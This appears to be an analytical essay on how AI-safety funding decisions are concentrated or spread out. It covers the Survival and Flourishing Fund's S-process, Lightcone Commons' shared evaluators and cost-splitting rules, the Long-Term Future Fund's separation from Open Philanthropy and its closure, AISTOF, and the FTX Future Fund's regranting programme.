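For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The main round, with the same three tracks, accounted for $14 million to $28 million of this, and its recommendations were due in September. Three new "theme rounds", with recommendations due in November, cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own evaluators and a budget of $2 million to $4 million.

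The fund says it wants the theme rounds to support work that previous rounds may not have supported. Tallinn is again the only donor, so one donor is deliberately widening what his money supports. However, two of the three themes are largely outside AI safety, so most of the added variety won't reach that field.

### What Tallinn still controls

Tallinn's influence begins with the choice of evaluators, because the fund draws up its list of candidates with him. The evaluators do change from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve evaluators, and three of them reappear among the nine named in 2025. All three were in the specialised tracks, while the named Main Track evaluators were new. But a donor will naturally invite people whose judgement he already respects, and they may share more of his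 assumptions than experts chosen at random would.

He also publishes his priorities. The evaluators may recommend projects outside them, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that they sometimes do.

The weights matter as much as the invitations. The Freedom and Fairness tracks had three evaluators each, but Freedom directed almost eight times as much money. Some of that gap could come from the evaluators' own curves, if those on the Fairness Track found fewer projects they wanted to fund, but the calculation also includes Tallinn's willingness to defer to each evaluator. Given the track totals, the twelve evaluators had at most the effective weight of nine or ten equal ones.

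Tallinn doesn't have to commit to a total in advance either. The fund estimated that the 2025 round would distribute $10 million to $20 million, but it recommended $34.33 million. Tallinn can also reject or change individual grants and fund projects that the process did not endorse. The published table credits every dollar to a track or to the Synthetic Mean, so outsiders can't tell which amounts he adjusted.

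In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the S-process lets a busy donor become better informed without much work. He doesn't need to investigate 88 projects himself, because he can compare what competing evaluators tell him and defer to whoever makes the best case. He may therefore keep more real authority than a donor who hears one agreed recommendation from a single staff. Twelve evaluators share the work of finding good projects and judging them first, but Tallinn can still overrule them all.

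The people who run the fund also have some power. On the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka complained that the fund's small board was risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed. His example was a rule that permanently bars applicants who appear to advocate violence, even in a joke about a fictional character. Habryka now runs Lightcone Commons, where several donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like, so he has an interest in the comparison. But *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a 2026 evaluator, also objected to new eligibility rules, some of which aimed to limit the share of money going to advocacy. Such rules apply to everyone in the round, so having more evaluators doesn't help an applicant the rules exclude.

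Tallinn gives other donors some control over where his money goes through matching pledges, which the fund introduced in 2025. An organisation with a matching pledge receives the money only if it raises outside donations. The fund listed 29 pledges worth $8.83 million. At the matching rates the organisations chose, they would need to raise about $15.4 million from others to claim the full amount. The fund hopes the pledges will diversify the field's funding and make its grantees more independent.

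Other donors can also use the evaluators' work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants the evaluators would have recommended beyond what Tallinn provided.

### Part-time evaluators and full-time grantmakers

Each evaluator directs a lot of money in little time. The 2025 round averaged about $2.9 million per evaluator. The fund expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, and $2.9 million over 30 hours is roughly $95,000 an hour.

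In practice, many evaluators spend much longer. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours and still felt short of time. After the 2025 round, he warned other donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he had relied substantially on heuristics because he could not seriously investigate every promising application.

The problem grew in 2026, when proposals rose from about 120 to about 200. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the evaluators, reports that he believes he read no application in full and that many colleagues lacked experience or misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could usefully spend more than $1.7 million. The head of the company that runs the fund replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals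 and could divide the rest among themselves. Mowshowitz considered the criticisms valid but remained positive about the process overall.

In May 2026, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned these part-time evaluators. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving had appealed for more grantmakers, saying that a shortage of them often left millions of dollars unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, a writer who had been a Main Track evaluator in 2024, found this hard to reconcile with his own experience. He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and argued that if it doesn't work, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

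Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's evaluators had supported four of them in 2025 with about $2.75 million in total.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might lack money. It might want funders other than Coefficient, or its next project might do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. It might also have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be in the queue for an investigation. What he knew about some of the fund's grantees made him doubt them, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. New staff on his team would probably spend most of their time creating new organisations, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

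His last point persuasively explains why Coefficient needs staff. Someone with 30 hours and 200 applications is unlikely to design an organisation and find a person to lead it. But the point doesn't show that part-time evaluators are bad at the simpler job of evaluating applications, and Coefficient could in principle hire temporary people for that while its permanent staff did the rest.

Alexander's choice between "works" and "harmful" leaves out a likely middle case. *SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that the fund's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. This is one evaluator's impression, but if it is roughly right, part-time evaluators are well worth having, even though full-time grantmakers might choose better. They are especially useful to organisations that already have as much of Coefficient's money as they want.

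The private information is harder to deal with. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund why it had turned down particular applicants. That could save Tallinn from paying for a project with a serious hidden problem. But it would also make his evaluators more likely to reject the same projects, including any that Coefficient had misjudged. Sharing facts, such as a missed deadline or a founder's departure, would carry less of this risk than sharing verdicts.

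## Lightcone Commons: several donors who share evaluators

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a version of the S-process that lets several large donors use the same evaluators and applications. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the platform, as well as the discussion forum LessWrong and an event venue called Lighthaven. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join, and he hopes to hold a round every three months.

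Donors and evaluators are separate classes of participant. An evaluator ranks projects in the order she would fund them if she were the only donor. A donor can rank projects too, and he can also delegate by ranking evaluators. He might let one evaluator direct his first $500,000, divide the next $500,000 between two others and give the rest to a group he already knows. He can bring his own evaluator, and a foundation can enter its staff as evaluators. Donors see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money.

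At Lightcone Commons, nobody can block a grant that someone else wants to make, because each donor controls only their own money. Habryka's team offers to pay grants on donors' behalf and may refuse to handle a particular one, but the donor can then pay it directly. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, Tallinn can reject a recommendation, and the fund's rules exclude some applicants.

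### The first round

Habryka published a tentative list of donors when he announced the platform.

| Donor | Amount announced in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other donors give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
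| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These amounts total about $24.3 million, and the effective number of donors is about 4.0. Two of the eight donors are pooled funds, but counting their contributors separately would raise the effective number to at most 4.3. Either way, donor concentration is far lower than at Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

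The effective number doesn't reflect one weakness. Tallinn's money depends on $10 million from others, whose amounts total $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz they would have totaled $9.3 million, too little to meet Tallinn's condition. Moskovitz's decision alone could therefore have removed $15 million, over 60% of the total, unless Tallinn waived the condition or another donor made up the shortfall.

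The sum is tiny for Moskovitz, about 0.5% of what Coefficient's staff expected Good Ventures to supply for AI grants in 2026. But people outside Coefficient could direct it, and he planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Habryka expected to announce the first round's recommendations around 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants and published a report on them. The table shows the amounts Habryka expected in July, which donors could change or withdraw until the round closed. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers, for instance, closed their fund in August.

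Habryka named seven evaluators for the round:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI
- Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at Epoch AI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- Nate Soares, MIRI's president
- Caleb Parikh, who runs the ARM Fund and headed the Long-Term Future Fund
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog *Aceso Under Glass*
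- Habryka himself

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts agreed to join in later rounds.

An evaluator earns 2% of the money that donors send through her, and the platform takes 3%. These fees are added on top of the donation, so someone who gives $1 million pays another $50,000, although large donors get a discount. The evaluator's $20,000 gives her a reason to do the work well, but also a reason to be popular with donors, which she could pursue by telling them what they already believe.

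### How donors split the cost

Suppose two donors bring $8 million and $2 million to a round. Both want a project to get $100,000, and the smaller donor would support a total of up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger donor pays $80,000 and the smaller pays $20,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, bringing its contribution to $70,000 of the $150,000 total.

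Donors who follow the same evaluator share the cost of her recommendations in the same way. If two evaluators recommend the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the money each has to direct. An evaluator's budget therefore often covers more projects than she expects, and Habryka advises evaluators to rank many more projects than they could pay for alone.

The rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for others to give first. Investors want to fund a good company early, because early money buys the most equity, but donors would rather give late. If others have already paid for a project that everyone likes, donors can spend their own money on things that only they care about. Lightcone Commons blames this for some of philanthropy's disappointing record, because people who feel they are paying more than their share tend to scale back their ambitions.

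A donor could still cheat. If the smaller donor in the example hid its interest in the first $100,000, the larger one would pay for all of it. Mowshowitz concedes that participants can game the system to some extent, but he thinks it would be obvious if they did.

Sharing costs also makes each donor's plans depend on the others'. If the larger donor left, the smaller one would have to pay $150,000 for the project instead of $70,000, or accept a smaller project. So whenever one donor changes a budget or a ranking, the others may change theirs too, and the round closes only when every donor has approved their own final list. If the revisions kept repeating without settling, Habryka could remove a donor from the round. Once the round closes, donors have two months to pay, and Habryka will permanently exclude any who don't.

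### When a shared evaluator adds a decider

A shared evaluator can make decisions more or less concentrated, depending on how much money the donors hand over. If the same two donors, with $8 million and $2 million, each choose all of their own grants, the effective number of deciders equals the effective number of donors, about 1.5. If each instead hands half his budget to the same evaluator, she directs 50% of the money, the larger donor 40% and the smaller donor 10%.

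Effective deciders = 1 / (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4

Most of the money the evaluator allocates came from a donor who had far too large a share, so the number of deciders has risen. If the donors had equal shares and handed more of their money to her, the number would fall.

| Donors | Share each hands to the evaluator | Effective deciders before | Effective deciders after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
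| $8 million and $2 million | 50% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Two equal donors | 80% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two equal donors | 100% | 2 | 1 |

There is a simple formula for the turning point. Let N be the effective number of donors, and suppose they all hand the same fraction s of their money to one evaluator and decide the rest separately. The sum of squared shares was 1/N and becomes s² + (1 − s)²/N. The new sum is smaller, which means more deciders, as long as s is below this value:

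Turning point = 2 / (N + 1)

Two equal donors can delegate up to two-thirds of their money to a shared evaluator before the effective number of deciders falls below two. Four equal donors can delegate up to 40% before it falls below four, and nine can delegate up to 20% before it falls below nine. A popular evaluator is therefore a bigger concern on a platform with many donors than on one with a dominant donor, where almost any delegation spreads out decisions.

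The first round's announced donors had an effective number of about four, so they could let a single evaluator decide roughly 40% of the money before deciders became more concentrated than donors. If they instead divided all the money equally among the seven evaluators, there would be seven effective deciders, well above the effective number of donors. If half went to one favourite and the other six shared the rest equally, there would be only 3.4.

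Donors will probably leave many of their funding decisions to evaluators. Habryka recommends that donors spend about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves, about 10 if they want to work out which evaluators to trust, and two or three if they bring their own evaluator. Choosing projects directly is therefore about as much work as becoming an evaluator, which takes at least 40 to 50 hours to get started. A donor with a company to run is unlikely to do that much work every three months.

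The number of deciders depends mainly on whether donors choose the same evaluators. A donor with ten hours to spend will tend to pick names he already knows, and most of the seven evaluators are well known in AI safety. But an evaluator's best recommendations get fully funded as more money follows her, so a donor who ranks evaluators by the value of their next recommendation should then switch to another. He can only do this if he can tell when her recommendations have become worse than someone else's, which is hard to judge in ten hours.

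Donors can also add deciders outside the quarterly rounds by giving people budgets for "direct grants", which those people make immediately on their own judgement, as regrantors do. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the grantor's budget is not refilled. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round but wants most successful applicants to eventually get some money this way within a week or two.

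### People who evaluate for several funders

Mowshowitz is the clearest case of someone who evaluates for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he was an evaluator in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The overlap is far from complete. Liron Shapira, one of the fund's six Main Track evaluators in 2026, was not among the seven people Habryka named. Habryka also published a list of people he would like to recruit. It includes Scott Alexander, a Main Track evaluator in 2024, who had not agreed to take part.

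Habryka says, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that he has helped distribute over $150 million through his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the ARM Fund and Lightspeed Grants, an earlier funding programme. Parikh's position is more unusual because he ran two of the round's donors and was also one of its evaluators. If both funds had followed his ranking, he would have directed about $4 million, or 16% of the announced money, not counting money from any other donor who followed it, and the list would have shown two donors although one person made the decisions for both.

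When funders share evaluators, applicants get fewer real second chances. A group that Mowshowitz underrates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund will face him again at Lightcone Commons. One shared evaluator does little harm, because the group will also face six other people there, any one of whom can get it funded. The harm would grow if Habryka recruited mostly from the same pool. Most people on his wish list are researchers and writers from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, which makes sense if he wants people with a record in the field but does less to bring in unfamiliar ideas.

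Habryka has a good deal of influence over that pool. An evaluator can join only if a donor brings her in or Habryka personally selects her. He also holds an introductory call with each new donor, and his own organisation raises money from the same circle of donors, including Tallinn. His share in the effective number reflects only the money he directs as an evaluator, but he also shapes which evaluators busy donors can choose from. Donors can limit his influence by bringing in evaluators he wouldn't have thought of, but those who know such people have less need for the platform's evaluators.

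### Shared applications and open debate

An applicant to Lightcone Commons fills in four short sections, which every donor, evaluator and direct grantor can read by default. The platform has also imported applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. Applicants to a fund that the nonprofit Ought sponsors also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied.

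For a small group, this is much better than writing a separate proposal for each funder. An application also no longer needs a speculation grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first hurdle, to be considered on the same terms as the others.

But a project may not have many careful readers. Habryka lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, partly to avoid the overload that strained the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Mowshowitz plans by default to leave out anything beyond his core interests, which should give him more time for the projects he understands best. If the other six do the same, however, a project in a neglected area may have one qualified reader or none, even if the effective number of deciders for the whole round is high.

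Before evaluators open an application, a screening team gives it several ratings from one to five stars, subject tags, and a score from Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. They easily could, because an evaluator with thousands of applications to choose from and 30 hours to review them will probably start with those with five stars.

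Evaluators can also see one another's rankings by default. They decide who may read their written assessments, but Habryka encourages them to share widely and to argue with each other, in writing or in recorded debates. Those who share and argue less will probably attract less money, since donors use the discussions to decide whom to trust.

Debate is useful because applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, and an evaluator who has worked with a group may know something that isn't in its application. But debate also makes evaluators' judgements less independent, which matters a great deal when one supporter is enough to get a group funded.

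Suppose four evaluators would each overlook a good but unusual project half the time. If they judge it separately, all four overlook it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If they talk until they agree, and their joint opinion is no more accurate than one person's, they overlook it 50% of the time. Discussion would have to cut that 50% to about 6% to do as well as separate judgments.

Bad projects are also more likely to find a supporter when evaluators judge independently. If each of four evaluators has a 10% chance of mistakenly supporting a bad project, the chance that at least one does is 34% if they judge independently and 10% if they always agree. Real evaluators fall between these extremes because they influence one another but don't agree on everything. Discussion should also make each of them somewhat more accurate. Still, open debate probably does more to protect donors from poor projects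 than to help unusual ones find a supporter.

The platform could keep much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Evaluators could write down a first ranking before they see anyone else's, and the staff could hide their own stars until then. Facts about an applicant, such as a failed project or a dispute with a former employer, could circulate from the start. Habryka's privacy settings allow some of this, since evaluators can keep their written assessments private, but the defaults encourage early sharing.

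Mowshowitz fears that becoming a known route to money could damage his "epistemic environment", meaning his ability to have honest conversations in which people aren't trying to win his support. He says this hasn't happened in his years with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he intends to watch for it. People seeking money have more reason to court an evaluator who serves several donors, and if they mislead him, the mistake affects every donor who follows his advice.

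After earlier rounds, Mowshowitz also published long guides to nonprofits that any donor could use for free. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that he had no time to update the guide that season and instead gives a shorter account of his choices, focused on Lightcone Commons. Donors on the platform can still read its evaluators' views in detail. What everyone else can see depends on the donors and evaluators themselves, since according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, each donor decides whether to publish his grants and each evaluator decides whether to publish her ranking.

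## The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund: many donors and very few managers

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of four pooled funds at EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Coefficient gave Resolution more than four times that total in a single grant. The fund's grants averaged about $43,000, and it specialised in individuals and new projects too small for most large funders to investigate. Members of the public could donate, and anyone could apply.

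### Who supplied the money

A fund open to the public can still depend on a few big gifts. In 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $1.35 million a year, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led its managers to reopen applications for two weeks, according to its April grant recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the end of 2021, reports in *Long-Term Future Fund* that it then received $2.58 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.42 million from a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Part of the pool therefore came from donors who already had staff or evaluators of their own.

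Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to a fundraising appeal by fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch, 2023). The effective number of donors was therefore at most 1 / 0.4², or 6.25, however many people gave the other 60%. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports effective altruism projects, Open Philanthropy's share was 84%, so the effective number was at most about 1.4.

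Small donors had no vote on grants, but the total they gave helped determine how good a project had to be to get funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* used invented but typical grants to show what different sums would buy over six months. With $1 million, the fund might pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. With $5 million, it could also afford a $15,000 Spanish translation of a series of essays.

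### Who made the decisions

In December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund told potential donors that five volunteers recommended its grants. In 2023, the fund still had about five managers at any given time, many of them guests. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and Caleb Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Most of the other managers had jobs in the field. Lawrence Chan, for example, worked on safety standards at ARC Evals, and Thomas Larsen ran the Center for AI Policy. By mid-2026, the fund had the equivalent of about one full-time worker.

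The chair assigned each application to one of the five managers, and in 2023 that manager was usually the only one to examine it before the chair took a second look. A different manager might have reached a different decision, but applicants couldn't choose who read their proposals.

When several managers did score a grant, the fund tended to approve it if one was very excited and the others were neutral. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, give the example of a $99,330 grant for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The lead investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who studied it doubted that it met the bar. The fund approved it after a vote.

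The rising threshold made such grants harder to approve. Suppose one manager gives a project the maximum score of 5 and two others give it equal, lower scores. To pass a threshold of 2.0, the project needs a score above 0.5 from each of the other two. At 2.5 it needs more than 1.25 from each, and at 2.9, the level in August 2023, more than 1.85. A lack of money therefore reduced the number of grants and made it harder for one enthusiastic manager to get a project funded. In practice the effect may have been weaker, because managers used their scores mainly to indicate whether a grant should pass the threshold and could adjust them when it moved.

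### The overlap with Open Philanthropy

Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, the chair of the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both worked for the funds as volunteers. Claire Zabel supervised them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to discuss strategy. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

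The same few people could thus influence decisions at both the field's largest funder and one of the main alternatives to it. The two funders also influenced each other. Bergal said her work at the fund had led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster and look into some areas sooner.

In 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy proposed separating it from EA Funds. EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down, and the changes also covered funding and oversight.

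| | Before the separation | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair of the Long-Term Future Fund | Bergal, also on Open Philanthropy's staff | Parikh, as interim chair |
| Open Philanthropy's contribution to grants | Fixed sums | $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months |
| Parikh's contact on the board | Zabel | A member who didn't work for Open Philanthropy |
| Operating costs | Open Philanthropy paid them all | EA Funds considered several other sources |

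EA Funds wanted more varied views among funders and hoped that small projects would become less dependent on one source. It also thought people would criticise Open Philanthropy more freely if it didn't put their next grant at risk. Open Philanthropy also wanted the separation to reduce the risk that one organisation's mistakes would damage the other's reputation.

EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working for Open Philanthropy, but its rules still allowed Open Philanthropy employees to be ordinary fund managers.

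### What happened to the money

The match initially made the fund's money more concentrated. By mid-September 2023, other donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million. Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of this new money, compared with 40% of the fund's money in 2022, so the new money had an effective number of donors of at most 2.25.

However, other donors now had more control over how much the fund received. Each dollar they gave added three dollars to its budget, and if they gave nothing, Open Philanthropy would give nothing either. The match excluded very large funders, because Zabel didn't want the fund to come to depend on another major donor. By December, donors had given at least $1.75 million, which filled the match. Parikh had expected only about $700,000 from individuals over six months.

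The fund nevertheless gave away much less than before. The earlier figures below come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the later ones from Zhang and colleagues.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

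Monthly payouts fell by 36%, but the separation probably wasn't the main cause. In his appeal, Linch blamed low donations largely on the collapse of FTX, which had also left many other organisations short of money, and partly on weak technology stocks and cryptocurrencies. The fund wanted to give away about $6 million in six months. Open Philanthropy's usual 40% share would have been $2.4 million, less than the $3.5 million it offered through the match.

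The timing may have done more harm, because the fund lost its guaranteed income during the summer and had to wait for other donors to give before it could collect the matching money that replaced it. Its bar for grants peaked around September, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the later increases to the fund's shortage of cash. Once donors had filled the match, the bar fell back to roughly its early 2023 level.

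The Long-Term Future Fund never replaced the money it had lost. In 2023, it wanted to spend $1 million a month. By December 2024, its *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* was arguing that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job properly. The fund gave away an estimated $3 million in 2025, compared with $12 million in 2022.

The financial separation was also incomplete. Open Philanthropy made two further grants to EA Funds totalling $5.03 million, for operating costs and for regranting through the two funds. Some of this was probably the matching money. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave another $602,000 for operating expenses, mainly salaries for operations and grant logistics staff. In 2023, EA Funds had put its operating costs at about $700,000 a year, so it may still have relied on Open Philanthropy for most of them.

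### Whether the separation changed the decisions

The effect on speed is uncertain. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a response, but some waited much longer, and the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal attributed the delays to part-time managers with other priorities and to her own role as a bottleneck. Her departure removed that bottleneck, but the fund also lost an experienced reader. It decided on 825 applications in the 11 months from May 2023, about 75 a month, compared with the roughly 70 a month it received in the year to March 2023. It therefore seems to have kept up with its workload, although these figures don't show how long each applicant waited.

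There is also little evidence that the managers began to choose different projects. The fund's best examples of independent judgement began before the separation. By 2024, it had supported Logan Smith for about two years, with $40,000 every six months. His team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a language model, and published results at around the same time as similar work at Anthropic. A senior safety researcher objected that Anthropic's results were much more valuable, but the fund had at least backed people outside the large institutions before the method became popular. When other funders became more interested in this kind of research, the fund raised its bar for supporting it, to encourage work on other agendas.

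The fund could evidently make distinctive choices while an Open Philanthropy employee chaired it, since even Zabel said it had often supported valuable projects her team hadn't come across. The separation removed a possible source of pressure, but nobody measured how much pressure there had been.

Deference to Open Philanthropy was harder to remove than shared staff, since managers who leave its payroll can still rely on its judgement to save time. One former manager said the managers had so little time that they leaned heavily on their personal networks and were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of new organisations with large budgets. In the same 2023 appeal that announced its independence, EA Funds estimated the Infrastructure Fund's ideal budget from the share of past grants it thought would meet Open Philanthropy's bar.

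In December 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's team launched the ARM Fund for donors who cared about AI risk but not necessarily about effective altruism or the far future. ARM Fund's *Grants* presented the team's earlier AI grants as its record. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring system as the Long-Term Future Fund's, with a likely threshold of 2.5 to 3. An applicant turned down by one fund would have faced much the same people at the other.

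### Why the managers closed the fund

Parikh explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now offered many of the grants that had once been the fund's speciality, and that its managers had other work that seemed more valuable. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to form deep views, because it leaves little time for building organisations or doing technical work. This was partly why the fund had relied on part-time managers.

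His other complaint concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which bore the legal risk. Some of the grants that most excited him went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to politics, and these took up a disproportionate amount of the centre's time. He gradually narrowed what he would consider to suit its operations. The centre therefore influenced grants that never reached it for approval, so a list of its refusals would understate its power. Parikh thought this was a reasonable choice for the centre and did not expect it to constrain the new fund in the same way.

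The managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, for existing applicants and the first Lightcone Commons round. They gave about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a replacement. About a quarter of the balance that donors had entrusted to the old managers therefore went to a team the donors hadn't chosen. Giving What We Can considered the transfer a good sign, since the managers could have spent the money themselves, but said that its 2023 decision to rely on the old fund did not carry over to the new one.

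Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time and was hiring a colleague in August 2026. He previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh advises him, and some of the old managers continue part-time at the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons. The closure may have added a decider for applicants, who can ask Lundin for money and still reach some of the old managers elsewhere.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

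JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in September 2023, just after EA Funds announced its separation from Open Philanthropy. He had spent a decade as a hedge fund manager, giving away much of what he earned. When Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* profiled him, the fund had raised over $10 million and paid out over $7 million. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* now reports over $30 million raised and more than 150 grants. The fund supports governance, technical alignment and evaluations of AI systems.

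JueYan Zhang appears to make the decisions largely on his own, without a committee like the Long-Term Future Fund's. He presumably chose this arrangement, since he had previously built and led a grants process with 20 evaluators. One manager can approve an urgent grant without waiting for part-time colleagues to vote. The fund describes itself as built for speed but gives no typical response time. It has made about 150 grants in about three years, or roughly one a week, which is fast for a fund with about one full-time worker.

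Urgent needs can be small. His Manifund profile lists $13,000 to help an American PhD student move to Britain for a temporary job at the government department that houses the AI Security Institute, and another payment towards a researcher's visa fees. It's unclear from the profile whether the fund supplied this money. A large funder would struggle to justify a three-month investigation of either request, and by the time it finished, the job might have gone to someone else.

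These grants helped people take up jobs, so they don't by themselves confirm Coefficient's statement that the fund supported technical safety research before Coefficient scaled up. The statement is plausible, but the fund could have filled only a small part of the funding gap. Coefficient's technical safety grants rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025, while JueYan Zhang's fund raised about $10 million a year for all its areas. The fund's contribution must have come mainly from choosing projects early.

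He is also one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, so he is less separate from the other funders than his own fund's structure suggests. Applicants he turns down there can still approach the other speculators. His own fund has no obvious second person to review applications, or to manage its donors' money if he decides to stop.

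## When a main donor stops: the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could lose its only manager while its donors still wanted to give. The FTX Future Fund had the opposite weakness. More than a hundred people could choose its grants, but all its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the fund lasted nine months. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from only a few areas and kept paying for the rest of Open Philanthropy's work. In both cases, projects lost funding because the donor withdrew, even though the people choosing the grants still wanted to support them.

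### How the Future Fund's regranting worked

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it with a handful of colleagues. When the Future Fund announced its regranting programme, it argued that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. It invited 21 part-time regrantors to test the idea and had more than 100 by April.

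*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that gave each regrantor between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away, with more budgets towards the lower end. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Regrantors sent recommended grants to the staff, who checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community. The staff approved grants by default and usually replied within 72 hours. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, got a short application form and some deference, but no budget.

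Regranting could be very fast. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund's staff approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

The fund paid regrantors based on how much they granted and how good their grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund's staff later supported projects the regrantor had started. This rewarded regrantors for finding good projects early but also gave them a reason to guess what the staff would like.

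The fund had spread its decisions less widely than the number of regrantors suggests. By mid-June, more than half of them had made no grants, while the most active had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund also kept their names private. When a reader asked for a list, other readers replied that applicants would flatter anyone on it and tailor proposals to their tastes. Those are real problems, but privacy meant that someone without connections couldn't approach the regrantors. They could apply through the fund's open call, but it lasted three weeks and the fund had no plans to repeat it soon.

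### What the regrantors changed

By mid-2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead and colleagues break them down by how the fund found them, so readers can compare what the regrantors and the staff supported.

| | Regrantors | Open call | Found by staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $27 million | $73 million |
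| Number for AI | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| Total for AI | $11 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| AI's share of the money | 35% | 19% | 7% |
| Number under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |

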